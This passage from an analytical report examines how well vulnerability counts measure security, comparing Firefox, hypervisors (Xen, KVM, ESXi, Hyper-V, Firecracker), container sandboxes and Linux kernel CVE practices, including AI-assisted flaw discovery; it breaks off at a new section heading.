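Mozilla's engineers have so far found no type or complexity of flaw that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. They have also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla therefore hopes to find every defect in Firefox. It thinks future models won't find flaws beyond human understanding either, because developers organise Firefox into parts that people can reason about. If so, better models will finish finding the flaws that people could have found with enough time.

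This argument is weakest where it moves from types of flaw to individual flaws. A model may be able to find every type and still miss many examples of each, just as elite researchers could have found all 271 flaws but hadn't. Mozilla's engineers could also judge only known flaws, so their sample would have excluded any that neither people nor the model could find.

The opposing view is that each better method finds a new set of flaws that earlier methods missed. The results from Firefox and Linux fit this view so far. Lbath and colleagues cite people on both sides. Some expect the surge to end once AI has gone through the existing code, and others argue that fixing one bug at a time will never be enough. Schneier took a position between them in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, written in April 2026. He expected AI to clear out the obvious flaws first and leave the subtle ones,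 and he listed the number of flaws and the difficulty of finding them among the main unknowns.

The two views disagree about how close people are to finding all the flaws, and later counts could help settle that:

| Later count | If people are close to finding all the flaws | If each method opens a new layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model searches the same code again | Few new flaws | Few new flaws |
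| A much better model searches the same code | Few new flaws | Many new flaws, some of them severe |
| Two very different methods search the same code | Mostly the same flaws | Mostly different flaws |
| Reports of severe flaws more than ten years old | A rise, then a lasting fall | A new rise with each better method |

The result in the first row fits both views, although a supplier would be most tempted to advertise it. There is already some evidence for the last row. Lbath and colleagues found that from July to October 2026, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, with no sign of exhaustion. However, they know the age of most flaws in the kernel but only 2% to 3% of those in other software. Both views also predict a rise at this stage, so the difference will appear only when the reports begin to fall and a better method comes along.

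New code could confuse the result, but searching Firefox's extended-support version, which changes little, would avoid most of this problem. Suppose Mozilla repairs every known flaw in that version, and a model that has clearly outperformed Mythos Preview on other code then searches it with at least as much effort. If the model finds only a handful of severe flaws, Mozilla's claim will look much stronger. If it finds another few hundred, the searches of early 2026, like earlier ones, will have left many severe flaws behind.

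## The records of hypervisors and small virtual machines

Hypervisors are harder to judge than browsers because escapes, the flaws that matter most, are only a small part of the record, so a few entries can determine which product looks safest. Suppliers also differ in what they publish and what they count as an escape.

### The parts a guest can reach

A virtual machine's guest is the operating system and programs inside it. The guest can attack the hypervisor only through the parts of the hypervisor that respond to it.

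One of these is processor handling. When an instruction would affect the real machine, the hypervisor often imitates the instruction's result in software, and a mistake in that code can corrupt the hypervisor's own memory.

The hypervisor also keeps tables that link each guest's memory addresses to physical memory. If it takes memory back from a guest but leaves an old link in place, the guest may be able to read or change data that now belongs to another customer.

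Emulated devices, such as network cards, disks, USB controllers and displays, process complicated data from the guest, so programmers have many chances to forget a check. On most machines that use KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, a separate program called QEMU imitates these devices. Many machines that run Xen, another open-source hypervisor, use QEMU too.

Management tools create, move and delete virtual machines. Attackers usually reach these tools over a network, not from inside a guest. *VMSA-2026-0006* (2026), an advisory from VMware's owner, Broadcom, covers two flaws in VMware's management tool, vCenter. Each has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and could endanger every virtual machine that vCenter manages, although neither lets an attacker escape from a guest.

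*Open Source Security Process Part 2* explains that Xen has its own code for scheduling and memory management, while KVM reuses Linux's. A flaw in Linux's general memory code can therefore threaten a KVM host without being listed as a KVM vulnerability.

Device software often runs as a restricted process on the host. A guest that takes over this process has left its virtual machine but may need a second flaw to control the host. The total number of escapes depends heavily on whether the first step alone counts as one.

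### Two early studies of Xen and KVM

Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013), in *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers*, examined the code of Xen and KVM and then the flaws reported in each. They classified every flaw by where the attacker starts, which hypervisor function lets the attack through, and which part of the system it compromises, details that a plain count of flaws omits.

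NIST later did a similar analysis, NISTIR 8221, using reports from 2016 and 2017. TheServerSide's *Forensic analysis helps close gaps in hypervisor vulnerabilities* gives the main results:

| Effect of the flaw | Xen | KVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service, such as a crash | 44% | 63% |
| Gain of privileges | 30% | 11% |
| Leak of information | 14% | 19% |

Excluding denial-of-service flaws would remove less than half of Xen's flaws but almost two-thirds of KVM's, so KVM's record would improve relative to Xen's. However, the KVM percentages may be based on very few flaws. They are consistent with a total of only 27, in which case the 11% would be three flaws.

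### Two, four or nine escapes from ESXi

ESXi (now also called ESX) is VMware's hypervisor for servers. Each virtual machine has a process called VMX, which runs in a sandbox on the host. VMware's advisories usually specify how far an attacker could get, so readers can separate the steps of an escape.

The best-known case is Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025), published on 4 March, which describes three flaws. The first let an administrator of a guest run code in the VMX process, because the software checked a value but used it later, when it could have changed. The second let code in that process write to the host's kernel and so escape the sandbox. The third leaked memory from the process. Broadcom said it had information suggesting that attackers had already used all three. Microsoft's threat intelligence team had reported the flaws.

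Three other advisories between March 2024 and July 2026 contain flaws of this kind. The table leaves out leaks.

| Advisory | Flaws that give control of the VMX process | Flaws that lead from there to the host | Flaws that reach the host directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| March 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| July 2025 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These advisories contain nine flaws that could be part of an escape. Four of the advisories include a complete route from guest to host, and two flaws were each enough for an escape on their own. A buyer could honestly report any of these three figures as the number of escapes. All three are minimums, because VMware published other advisories in this period.

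The March 2024 flaws included mistakes in two emulated USB controllers. The advisory, as reproduced by CERT-Renater, credits two teams with independently finding one of these mistakes, and one team did so through a Chinese hacking contest. CERT-EU describes the flaw that allowed an escape from the sandbox.

One of the July 2025 flaws, in the channel through which virtual machines communicate with the host, belongs in different columns for different products. According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the damage on ESXi stays within the VMX sandbox, whereas on Workstation and Fusion, VMware's products for desktop computers, it may reach the computer running them. The other flaw in that cell affects ESXi only in configurations that VMware doesn't support.

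Counting by supplier instead of product causes a similar problem. ThaiCERT's *Broadcom Patches Critical VM Escape Vulnerability in VMware Workstation and Fusion* (2026) describes two more flaws that could let a guest run code on its host, neither of which affects ESXi. Cyber Daily reports that VMware's disclosures rose by 180.9% in the year to May 2026, an increase that VulnCheck links to AI tools. That total covers everything VMware sells, so an ESXi customer can learn little from it about whether escapes had become more common.

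### Xen, KVM and the flaws in QEMU

Xen has the most complete record of the five products compared here. The Xen Project says in *Security vs Features* that it publishes an advisory for every vulnerability discovered in a supported configuration, and often for flaws in Linux and QEMU as well. It adds that researchers like to try new analysis techniques on Xen. Both the advisory policy and the researchers' attention make Xen's record longer.

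The Xen Project's list has 494 advisories from March 2011 to 28 July 2026, excluding unused and withdrawn numbers. Ten have titles that describe a breakout or a gain of privileges over the host, all from 2012 to 2017. Later flaws may also have allowed escapes, since many titles name only the mistake and not its effect. For example, the title of a 2015 advisory mentions large page mappings but not that the flaw let a guest take control of the whole machine. GCVE lists running an attacker's code and gaining privileges among the possible effects of Xen flaws published in October 2026.

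KVM has no comparable list. Linux's developers record its flaws among thousands of other kernel CVEs, usually without a severity score. They assign CVEs to almost any fix that might affect security, so someone counting KVM escapes would have to read the fixes one by one. In 2021 Felix Wilhelm of Google published what he believed was the first public account of an escape through KVM that didn't rely on a flaw in QEMU or a similar program.

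KVM had many bugs despite its few published escapes. In 2015, engineers adapted the tests that Intel uses on its own processors and ran them on KVM. They found and fixed 117 bugs, including six vulnerabilities, that ordinary software testing had missed.

QEMU has a large effect on the comparison. Xen's list includes 15 advisories whose titles describe memory errors or a gain of privileges in QEMU. Three are in code specific to Xen. The other 12 are in ordinary emulated devices, such as a floppy drive, a USB controller and several network and display cards, which a KVM machine can have too. Adding them as possible escapes gives:

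| What is counted | Xen | KVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escapes through the hypervisor alone | 7 | 1 |
| The same, plus possible escapes through QEMU | 22 | 13 |

Xen has seven times as many escapes as KVM when QEMU flaws are excluded, but less than twice as many when they are included. All four figures are minimums, and KVM's figure with QEMU is probably much too low, because Xen's developers list only the QEMU flaws that affect Xen users. For an operator who runs KVM with a smaller program in place of QEMU, the relevant count is KVM's figure without QEMU, plus any flaws in the replacement.

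### Microsoft's labels for Hyper-V

Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor is closed source, so outsiders can't trace its flaws through the code. Microsoft publishes CVEs for it in monthly updates and labels each one by effect. Escapes are hard to count from these labels because "elevation of privilege" can mean either gaining control of the host from a guest or gaining more rights on a machine where the attacker's code is already running.

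Hyper-V's record of real attacks depends on whether we count all exploited flaws or only those used to escape a guest. In January 2025, Microsoft fixed three elevation-of-privilege flaws in a Hyper-V component after attackers had already exploited them. It didn't describe any of them as a way out of a guest, so only the broader count would include them.

Hyper-V has had flaws that affect the host. In May 2021 Microsoft fixed one in its virtual switch that could let a guest crash the host or run code on it. Only part of the switch's code is formally verified.

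### Firecracker's five entries

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines called microVMs. They have only a few emulated devices, so there is less code for a guest to attack. Firecracker relies on KVM to handle the processor and memory, and a companion program called the jailer further isolates each Firecracker process.

According to *firecracker-microvm Vulnerabilities*, Firecracker had five CVEs from 2019 to June 2026, none of them on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

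| Published | Flaw | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2019 | Reads and writes outside the guest's memory | Usually a crash, perhaps code running in the Firecracker process |
| August 2020 | Network device can freeze under heavy traffic | One microVM stops receiving data |
| October 2020 | Console buffer can grow without limit | The process uses too much memory |
| January 2026 | Faulty file handling in the jailer | Overwritten files on the host |
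| April 2026 | Write outside the permitted memory in an optional component | A crash, perhaps code running on the host |

Even a list this short is easy to get wrong. stack.watch's *Amazon Firecracker* listed one flaw for 2020, involving the console buffer, and omitted the network freeze that Iorga (2020) had announced two months earlier in *CVE-2020-16843*. The omission matters little to a buyer who cares about escapes, but the freeze made up one-third of Firecracker's record at the time.

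The 2019 flaw would probably count as an escape in a cautious tally, because its announcement did not rule out that a guest could run code in the Firecracker process. The announcement said that under the recommended setup, such an attacker would still be an unprivileged user with a restricted set of system calls and no view of the host's files. Solar Designer (2022) reported that researchers who tried to exploit the flaw kept running into guard pages, blocked stretches of memory that stop a program when it touches them. The researchers didn't know where some of these pages came from, so Firecracker's users seem to have had a protection that nobody had planned.

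The January 2026 flaw was in the jailer, which AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes as a second line of defence in case a user gets out of a microVM. A flaw there therefore matters most to someone who has already found another flaw that lets them out of the microVM. Counting flaws individually does not account for such combinations.

The AI company Anthropic found the April flaw in a search, and AWS thanks it for the report in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). An attacker needed full control of the guest, and running code on the host also required other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The faulty component was off by default, and AWS said none of its services were affected.

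In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, published the same day, Carlini and colleagues also report that the model found a flaw in software that runs virtual machines and is written in a memory-safe language, which is designed to prevent most memory errors. The flaw was in code where the programmer had switched those protections off, as such software must do in places to work with hardware. A guest could write outside its own memory and easily crash the host's process, but the model couldn't produce a working escape. Firecracker is also written in a memory-safe language, so this may be the same flaw, but neither Anthropic nor AWS has linked the two.

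Three of Firecracker's five flaws affected only recent versions. The 2019 flaw was in two releases, the network freeze was in three, and the flaw that Anthropic reported began with version 1.13.0. Firecracker is young and small, so its record, unlike Firefox's or Linux's, is mostly about new code.

Firecracker had no CVEs from 2021 to 2025, then two within four months. A buyer at the end of 2025 could have cited five years without a CVE, but part of the code behind the next serious flaw was only months old.

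### How the ranking depends on the rules

| Product | Record | Escapes | Known attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xen | 494 advisories, March 2011 to July 2026, some for QEMU, Linux or processors | At least 10, or 7 without QEMU | None given in the list |
| KVM with QEMU | CVEs from two projects, with KVM's mixed into Linux's | At least 1 through KVM alone, and at least 12 possible ones through QEMU | No well-known case |
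| ESXi | 4 advisories, March 2024 to July 2026 | At least 2 by a single flaw and 2 by a combination | All three flaws of March 2025 |
| Hyper-V | CVEs in monthly updates, labelled by effect | At least 1, but labels don't allow a full count | Three flaws in January 2025, not described as escapes |
| Firecracker | 5 CVEs, 2019 to June 2026 | 2 possible | None known |

Xen's list of vulnerabilities is far longer than Firecracker's, partly because Xen's developers disclose every flaw found in a supported configuration and include flaws in other people's software. Firecracker's five CVEs exclude flaws in KVM, on which every Firecracker microVM depends. If KVM's escape vulnerabilities were added, Firecracker's record would be no better than plain KVM's, though still better than that of KVM with QEMU.

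ESXi has the worst record in the table if only attacks are counted. It is also popular with large companies that criminals and spies want to break into, and it attracts investigators who publish what they find. The March 2025 flaws became public because somebody noticed attackers using them. If an attacker escaped from a guest on a cloud company's own servers, only that company might be able to see the evidence.

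### What Xen's past predicted

Xen's advisory list is long enough to test whether the record from early years predicted the record from later ones. The table groups advisories by year of publication. It includes three advisories from 2012 under that year, although the list dates them to May 2013.

| Year | Advisories | Year | Advisories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 27 | 2020 | 47 |
| 2013 | 48 | 2021 | 32 |
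| 2014 | 32 | 2022 | 33 |
| 2015 | 48 | 2023 | 23 |
| 2016 | 36 | 2024 | 19 |
| 2017 | 46 | 2025 | 10 |
| 2018 | 29 | 2026, to 28 July | 32 |
| 2019 | 27 | | |

At first, the number of advisories in one five-year period would have been a good forecast for the next. There were 191 advisories from 2012 to 2016 and 181 from 2017 to 2021. Single years were much less predictable. From 2013 to 2025, the average was 33 advisories a year, and a forecast that repeated the previous year's count would typically have missed by about 13. Chance alone would produce a typical miss of about 8.

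Most of the extra variation came from bursts in one or two components. Three of the largest jumps before 2026 have this pattern:

| Jump | Extra advisories | Where they came from | That component's count before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 to 2015 | 16 | QEMU and its setup | 0 and 13 |
| 2016 to 2017 | 10 | Grant tables, which let guests share memory | 0 and 10 |
| 2019 to 2020 | 20 | Xenstore, a shared database of settings, and event channels, which carry signals | 0 and 16 |

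Without these groups, the counts would have been nearly flat, at 32 and 35, 36 and 36, and 27 and 31. A rise from zero to ten or more is hard to attribute to chance, even though one can always find some group that explains a jump after the fact. More likely, someone found one flaw in a neglected component and others then searched that component closely. Xenstore had another nine advisories in 2022, all published on one day. At least in Xen, a burst of advisories in one component did not mean that the whole hypervisor had got worse.

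The publication dates also don't show when people found the flaws. One of those nine advisories is numbered 326, which falls among the numbers from mid-2020, so the developers had probably known of the problem for more than two years when it was published.

Advisories rose sharply in 2026 after a decline that had looked like depletion. They had fallen every year after 2022, to 10 in 2025, the lowest since 2011, and a forecast that extended this trend would have been too low. The developers published 13 on 28 July 2026 alone, and their numbering had reached 520 by 13 October, which could bring the year's total to 44. The rise looks slightly smaller in CVEs, from 17 in 2025 to 42 by the end of July, because one advisory can cover several.

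Unlike in the earlier jumps, no single component accounts for more than about four of the 32 advisories. A new search method that works on all kinds of code would produce this pattern, and there is direct evidence that such a method found at least one flaw. The public vulnerability database run by CIRCL (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.6 with discovering a flaw in grant tables and the researcher Rafal Wojtczuk with recognising it as a security problem. The flaw affected every version since 4.0, released in 2010, so it was missed during the burst of attention to grant tables in 2017.

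People were also still finding flaws in the usual way. According to GCVE (2026), an engineer at XenServer, which sells a product based on Xen, found a serious memory-mapping flaw that became public in March 2026. The credits for one or two advisories can't show how much of the increase came from AI.

Developers also kept making new mistakes, and in Faghani's terms their repairs were adding to η. stack.watch's *Citrix Xen* describes a flaw from October 2026 in the protection against Zenbleed, a processor flaw that leaks data. When developers reorganised the original fix, they reversed a condition, so the protection was off when it should have been on. According to their titles, at least four older advisories also cover flaws caused by an earlier fix.

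About a dozen of Xen's 42 advisories from 2023 and 2024 have little to do with the quality of its code. They concern data leaks caused by processors that guess what a program will do next and start doing it early. Other hypervisors on the same processors needed similar protection, so these advisories don't help a buyer choose between Xen and its competitors.

The rules can also shorten the list. Xen Project's *Request for Comment* proposed issuing no advisory for certain bugs if no known operating system was vulnerable, and gave an example from 2016 that would have been left out. Two of the July 2026 advisories withdraw or limit support for old features. That is sensible because customers should stop using risky code, but future flaws in those features may never enter the record, as happened with flaws in old versions of Firefox.

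### Rewards as a measure of difficulty

The price companies offer for an escape gives some information that a count of past vulnerabilities can't. If they offer large sums and few people collect them, escapes are probably hard to find.

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers demonstrate unknown flaws in fully patched products. The organisers pay the winners and pass the flaws to the suppliers. In 2016 they offered an extra $75,000 for an escape from VMware Workstation. In 2025 Nguyen Hoang Thach of the Singapore firm STAR Labs won $150,000 for the contest's first escape from ESXi, using a flaw in the VMXNET3 virtual network adapter.

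Thach did it again in 2026, with a different flaw in the same adapter. According to the Zero Day Initiative (2026), which runs the contest, the software failed to check data from the guest, so it could write past the end of an array and let an attacker run code as the hypervisor. Unlike in the study of Mozilla's components, a past flaw was a good guide to where the next one would be, though this may be only because one skilled person had learned to look there.

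Google's kvmCTF, which opened in 2024, pays $250,000 for a full escape from a KVM virtual machine and $20,000 for crashing the host. A vulnerability record would count each flaw as one entry, despite the difference in reward. Flaws in QEMU don't qualify, so the rewards reflect the security of KVM alone. If a customer's machines also use QEMU, an attacker may find it easier to escape through that.

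An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Suppose a team would need $150,000 worth of work to search KVM properly and has a 50% chance of finding an escape and winning $250,000. The expected reward is $125,000, so the search isn't worth starting, even if KVM has dozens of escapes left. Someone who finds one may secretly sell it for more, or use it. Claiming the reward also requires demonstrating the escape, which can take much longer than finding the flaw.

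A claimed reward shows that at least one person could find an escape at that price, but not how many escapes remain. Contest rules also affect when flaws are reported. Researchers may save a flaw for months until the next event, so a cluster of VMware advisories in July can reflect a contest in May.

Cheaper searching makes a reward worth pursuing at lower odds. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. If a team could search KVM and build a working escape for that much, the $250,000 reward would be worth pursuing with only an 8% chance of success. Several teams could then win a prize that nobody had claimed for years, even though KVM's code had not become any worse.

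## The records of kernels, containers and sandboxes

Unlike a virtual machine, a container shares the host's kernel, so Linux's record matters more to container users than the container software's record. In 2026 Ubuntu, which publishes a version of Linux, issued a notice about flaws in the kernel's networking code known as Dirty Frag. Someone already running a program on a machine could use them to gain more privileges, or possibly to escape a container. The notice lists four CVEs for Dirty Frag, all in Linux's record.

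### What a hostile program can reach

A small program called runc starts most containers, including Docker's. It uses the kernel to set up each container, starts the first program inside, and then does almost nothing. From then on, the kernel keeps the containers apart.

Operators can reduce how much kernel code a container can reach by adding a system-call filter, which lists the calls the container's programs may make. The kernel refuses all others. Docker's default filter blocks a few dozen of Linux's several hundred calls. But a filter doesn't protect against flaws in the code behind the permitted calls, and it can't check everything a program passes to the kernel. For example, it can stop a program from opening any files, but it can't block only certain files, because the file's name is stored in the program's memory, which the filter can't read.

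Google's gVisor goes further by putting a substitute kernel between the container and the host, where it runs as an ordinary program. When a program in the container opens a network connection, gVisor normally handles the request with its own networking code. It still needs the host for some work, but a strict filter limits the calls it can make. An attacker therefore usually has to take over gVisor and then find a host flaw that those few calls can reach.

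WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that began in web browsers and is now also common on servers. A runtime such as Wasmtime translates a WebAssembly program into machine code that can use only its own block of memory. The program can't make system calls. It can only call functions that the operator supplies, so it can't open files unless one of those functions does that. A mistake in the translation can produce machine code that reads or writes outside the block.

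### Why so many Linux fixes get a CVE

Linux's vulnerability record changed in February 2024, when the project began assigning its own CVEs. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that others had often assigned them inappropriately and that the developers wanted control over the process. According to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* (2025), the project went from issuing no CVEs to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025.

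According to the documentation, the numbers are large because almost any kernel bug might help an attacker, and developers fixing a bug often can't tell whether it could. The team therefore prefers to assign too many CVEs rather than too few.

*Linux CVE assignment process* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026) describes how the Linux CVE team decides which fixes get a CVE. Linux receives about nine changes an hour, and its developers mark the ones that repair bugs so that others can copy them into older versions. The team's three members review these fixes, about 30 a day. One reads them in an email program, another checks suggestions from language models, and the third combines text searches with manual review. If two of the three vote for a fix, it gets a CVE. In February 2026 the team was issuing about 60 a week, or roughly two for every seven fixes it reviewed.

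The team counts any crash that a user can trigger, memory errors, and leaks of secrets. It also counts many bugs that only produce a warning. Linux normally logs a warning and continues, but some operators, including many cloud companies, set it to halt the machine instead. On those machines, anyone who can trigger the warning can cause an outage. Kroah-Hartman says the total would drop greatly if this setting didn't exist.

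Other serious bugs don't count. The team can't assign a CVE for data loss or corruption, because the CVE Program's definition doesn't cover it, although Kroah-Hartman thinks it should. Processor flaws are the manufacturer's responsibility. A flaw that an attacker can trigger only with a malicious disk image usually doesn't count. Excluding these flaws can lower a total considerably. After Kroah-Hartman removed duplicates and false reports from a list of 79 flaws attributed to Claude Mythos Preview, 20 bugs remained, and seven of them required a malicious disk image.

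The team doesn't rate severity. Jones (2024), a member of the team, argues in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* that it can't, because a flaw that nobody can reach on one machine may be easy to exploit on another. A minor flaw may also be one step in a longer attack.

Critics say the team assigns too many CVEs. *3 Months of Kernel CVEs* (2024), by TuxCare, which sells Linux patches, describes most of the early entries as trivial bug fixes, and heise's *Linux* reports similar complaints from kernel developers. The team had withdrawn only 254 of its first 10,000 CVEs, but this is weak evidence that the rest were real vulnerabilities, because someone has to examine an entry before disputing it, and few people have time to examine thousands.

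The record also leaves out flaws that a buyer would want to know about. The team normally assigns a CVE only after developers have released a fix, and never assigns one for unsupported versions. A customer running an unsupported kernel may see few new entries because nobody is checking it, as with old versions of Firefox.

### Why the old and new counts don't fit together

Przymus and colleagues report about 84 Linux CVEs a year between 2006 and 2018. After the kernel project took over assigning CVEs in 2024, the average was 14 a day, about 60 times the old rate. The code can't have become 60 times worse. Before 2024, a fix got a CVE if somebody noticed it and asked for one. Now a team reviews every fix that goes into a supported version.

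The old CVE counts were probably much too low. According to Jones, maintainers who copied only the fixes with CVEs into their own versions of Linux missed hundreds of others that mattered for security. The new counts include many bugs that few attackers could use. There is no simple factor for converting between the two, because the share of fixes that somebody noticed before 2024 must have varied from year to year.

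The new team has also been adding CVEs for old fixes, which changes the totals for past years. Two of Kroah-Hartman's tables show how much. The earlier one appeared in a May 2024 message on Solar Designer's security mailing list. Kroah-Hartman posted the later one as gregkh after the team assigned its 10,000th CVE. Both tables group CVEs by the year of the fix, not the year the team assigned them.

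| Year of the fix | CVEs by 1 May 2024 | CVEs when the team reached 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 13 | 17 |
| 2021 | 304 | 732 |
| 2022 | 43 | 2,041 |
| 2023 | 180 | 1,464 |
| 2024 | 435, for part of the year | 3,069 |
| 2025 | – | 2,421 |

In the first table, 2021 has seven times as many CVEs as 2022. In the second, 2022 has almost three times as many as 2021, although the fixes from those years had not changed. The figure for 2019 is two because the team had barely begun to review that year's fixes, not because developers fixed only two vulnerabilities.

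Counting by publication date also causes a problem, because a peak can include old fixes or a backlog of reviews. Spengler (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May*, counts 1,073 CVEs in May 2024, 905 in February 2025 and 1,051 in December 2025, but all three peaks include entries for old fixes. Schaumann (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, noticed that the team had published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours in July. Kroah-Hartman replied on Solar Designer's list that six weeks of conferences and holidays had delayed the reviews of fixes that had been waiting for weeks.

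The rules have also changed since June 2024, when Jones described the process. A fix then needed three votes, and one with two votes went to a second review. Two votes are now enough. Jones listed data corruption among the problems to look for, but Kroah-Hartman now says the team can't count it.

Counts since 2024 are much easier to compare with one another than with older ones. The level TechSpot reported, about 500 per release, lasted almost two years, from release 6.9 to 6.19, before the steep rise of 2026. Spengler counted 177 CVEs in March 2026, 378 in April and 892 in May with a few days left in the month, and says the May figure includes no entries for old fixes. The 2026 total was 9,787 by 30 November, compared with 2,667 for 2025, according to Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026).

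AI tools are the most likely main cause of the increase. A maintainer quoted by Willison (2026) said that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day within about two years. In a conversation with the developer Daniel Stenberg, Kroah-Hartman attributed the increase to fixes for old flaws and said that developers weren't adding more faulty code. The figures on when flaws entered the kernel support the first claim, but they support the second less strongly because people have had less time to find flaws in recent code.

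A measure that doesn't depend on CVEs is better for trends that cross 2024. One such measure is Beale's rate of repairs to earlier fixes, which was nearly constant from 2019 to 2025 while the CVE count rose many times over.

### What 6,464 CVEs show

Przymus and colleagues studied 6,464 CVEs in six long-supported versions of Linux, comparing the changes that introduced the flaws with the changes that repaired them. The median change that introduced a flaw added 56 lines, while the median repair added four. The averages were 575 lines and nine.

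They also examined 23 of the large changes by hand. Almost all either added complete features, such as drivers, or reorganised existing code. One added a file system of more than 24,000 lines. Another introduced a flaw in the display code by renaming variables. Most were competent work that other developers had reviewed. The mistakes were often in code that takes requests from ordinary programs or handles several tasks at once.

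The study doesn't test whether large changes are especially dangerous. A change of 5,000 lines would contain more flaws than one of 50 even if every line were equally risky. To show that size itself matters, the researchers would have needed to compare these changes with others that introduced no known flaws.

The study found almost no connection between a flaw's severity and how quickly it was repaired. It used severity scores from the NVD, which rates Linux flaws even though the kernel's developers have asked it to stop. It counted each flaw once for every repair in each version studied.

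| Severity in the NVD | Cases | Median time from introduction to repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 119 | 1,562 days |
| Medium | 13,417 | 1,881 days |
| High | 6,049 | 2,066 days |
| Critical | 108 | 2,115 days |
| No score | 13,164 | 2,037 days |

The correlation between severity and speed was −0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Critical flaws took longer than minor ones, though there were few of either.

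However, these times start when the flaw entered the code, not when somebody reported it. For most of those five or so years, nobody knew the flaw existed, so its severity couldn't have made anyone hurry. Even if developers repaired critical flaws in two days and minor ones in two months, the difference would be hard to detect in totals that include years before discovery. The result is therefore weak evidence of how quickly developers respond to a serious report.

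The scores are also too similar to be useful for ranking flaws. More than 95% have the same values in five fields, which describe a simple attack by someone who already has limited access to the machine. A hostile program in a container already has that access. (The paper states that most of the flaws allow attacks over a network, but by its own counts about 97% of the scored ones require local access.) One field can mark an escape from a sandbox or virtual machine, but it is set for only 3 of the 2,219 scored flaws in version 6.6, presumably because assessors treat a kernel flaw as harming only the kernel, even when taking over the kernel is enough to escape a container. A buyer therefore can't use the NVD's scores to count container escapes.

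Przymus and colleagues also found that newer versions got their repairs sooner. The median time a flaw lasted before repair was 1,112 days for version 6.12, released in 2024, and 2,677 days for version 5.4, released in 2019. These medians overstate how much sooner repairs reach newer versions, because much of the difference would appear even if developers repaired every version on the same day. Suppose they repair two flaws in 2025, one from 2012 and one from 2023. The older flaw lasted 13 years and is in both versions. The newer one lasted two years and is only in version 6.12. The median is then 13 years for version 5.4 and 7.5 years for version 6.12.

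### How much of Linux's record applies to one machine

Each machine uses only part of Linux, because most of the code is drivers and features for other hardware. Each CVE lists the files that contain the flaw, so operators can check whether their own kernel includes them. Kroah-Hartman estimated in July 2026 that about 10% of CVEs would apply to a normal system after this check. The February estimate was about 10 out of 60 a week, or about 17%.

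If 10% is right, an operator would have had to consider about 980 of the 9,787 CVEs recorded for 2026. But a program inside a container may not be able to reach all of those. Some are in code that only the host's administrator can use, and a system-call filter may block others. The share also depends on the container's settings, because giving a container direct access to a device also exposes that device's driver.

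Some kernel features probably matter far more than their size suggests. Greg Kroah-Hartman notes that Linux 5.15, released in 2021, introduced more CVEs than any other release, but he does not know why. That release added, among other things, a large driver for reading Windows disks. A server that never loads the driver avoids its flaws.

### Flaws in the sandbox and flaws beneath it

The records of runc, gVisor and Wasmtime are all far shorter than Linux's, but their entries describe very different failures.

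A flaw in runc can expose the host directly, because runc has full privileges while it sets up a container. In 2019 its developers fixed a flaw that let a hostile container overwrite the runc program and run code with full control of the host. In 2024 they fixed another that left a container with access to the host's files. They disclosed three more in November 2025. In each, an attacker who could influence a container's setup could redirect a file operation at the right moment, leaving sensitive kernel files without their usual protection, and then crash the host or escape the container.

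Those three flaws came from similar mistakes in the same part of the program, and several people helped find them. As with Xen's grant tables, the burst probably came from a closer search of one weak area.

An entry in gVisor's record may not involve the host. One flaw from 2018 let a program overwrite the memory of other processes in the same sandbox, but did not let it escape. Another 2018 flaw was in the filter between gVisor and the host, which permitted a system call for renaming files. This would have helped an attacker who had already taken over gVisor, much as a flaw in Firecracker's jailer would help an attacker who had already escaped a microVM.

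Wasmtime's most serious flaws tend to be in the code that translates programs. In 2023 its developers fixed one that could let a WebAssembly program on an ordinary Intel or AMD processor read and write memory outside its own block. An attacker could then interfere with the runtime or with other programs in the same process, but would usually also need a kernel flaw to control the whole machine.

| Product | A flaw in the product itself can give | When a Linux kernel flaw matters |
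| --- | --- | --- |
| runc | Control of the host | As soon as the container starts, if a permitted call can reach it |
| gVisor | Control of the substitute kernel, or sometimes less | Mainly after the attacker controls gVisor |
| Wasmtime | Access to the runtime's process | Mainly after the attacker controls that process |

Directly comparing the vulnerability records of runc and gVisor can rank their security in the wrong order. An ordinary container started by runc relies on Linux to handle files, memory and networking, so flaws in that code are counted against Linux rather than runc. gVisor's record includes such flaws because it does the same work with its own code.

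Suppose that in one year people find three flaws in runc and 12 in gVisor. They also find 980 flaws in the parts of Linux that an operator uses. A program in an ordinary container can reach 98 of these, while an attacker who controls gVisor can reach ten. (All these figures except the 980 are invented.)

| | Ordinary container | gVisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries in the product's own record | 3 | 12 |
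| Kernel flaws a hostile program can reach at once | 98 | 0 |
| Kernel flaws within reach after taking over the sandbox | – | 10 |
| Flaws an attacker usually needs | 1 | 2 |

gVisor's record is four times as long, but the ordinary container has 101 flaws that might each be enough for an escape. With gVisor, an attacker would usually need one of the 12 and one of the ten at the same time. A few flaws may allow a direct escape from gVisor, so real results would be less tidy.

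### How often people build working exploits

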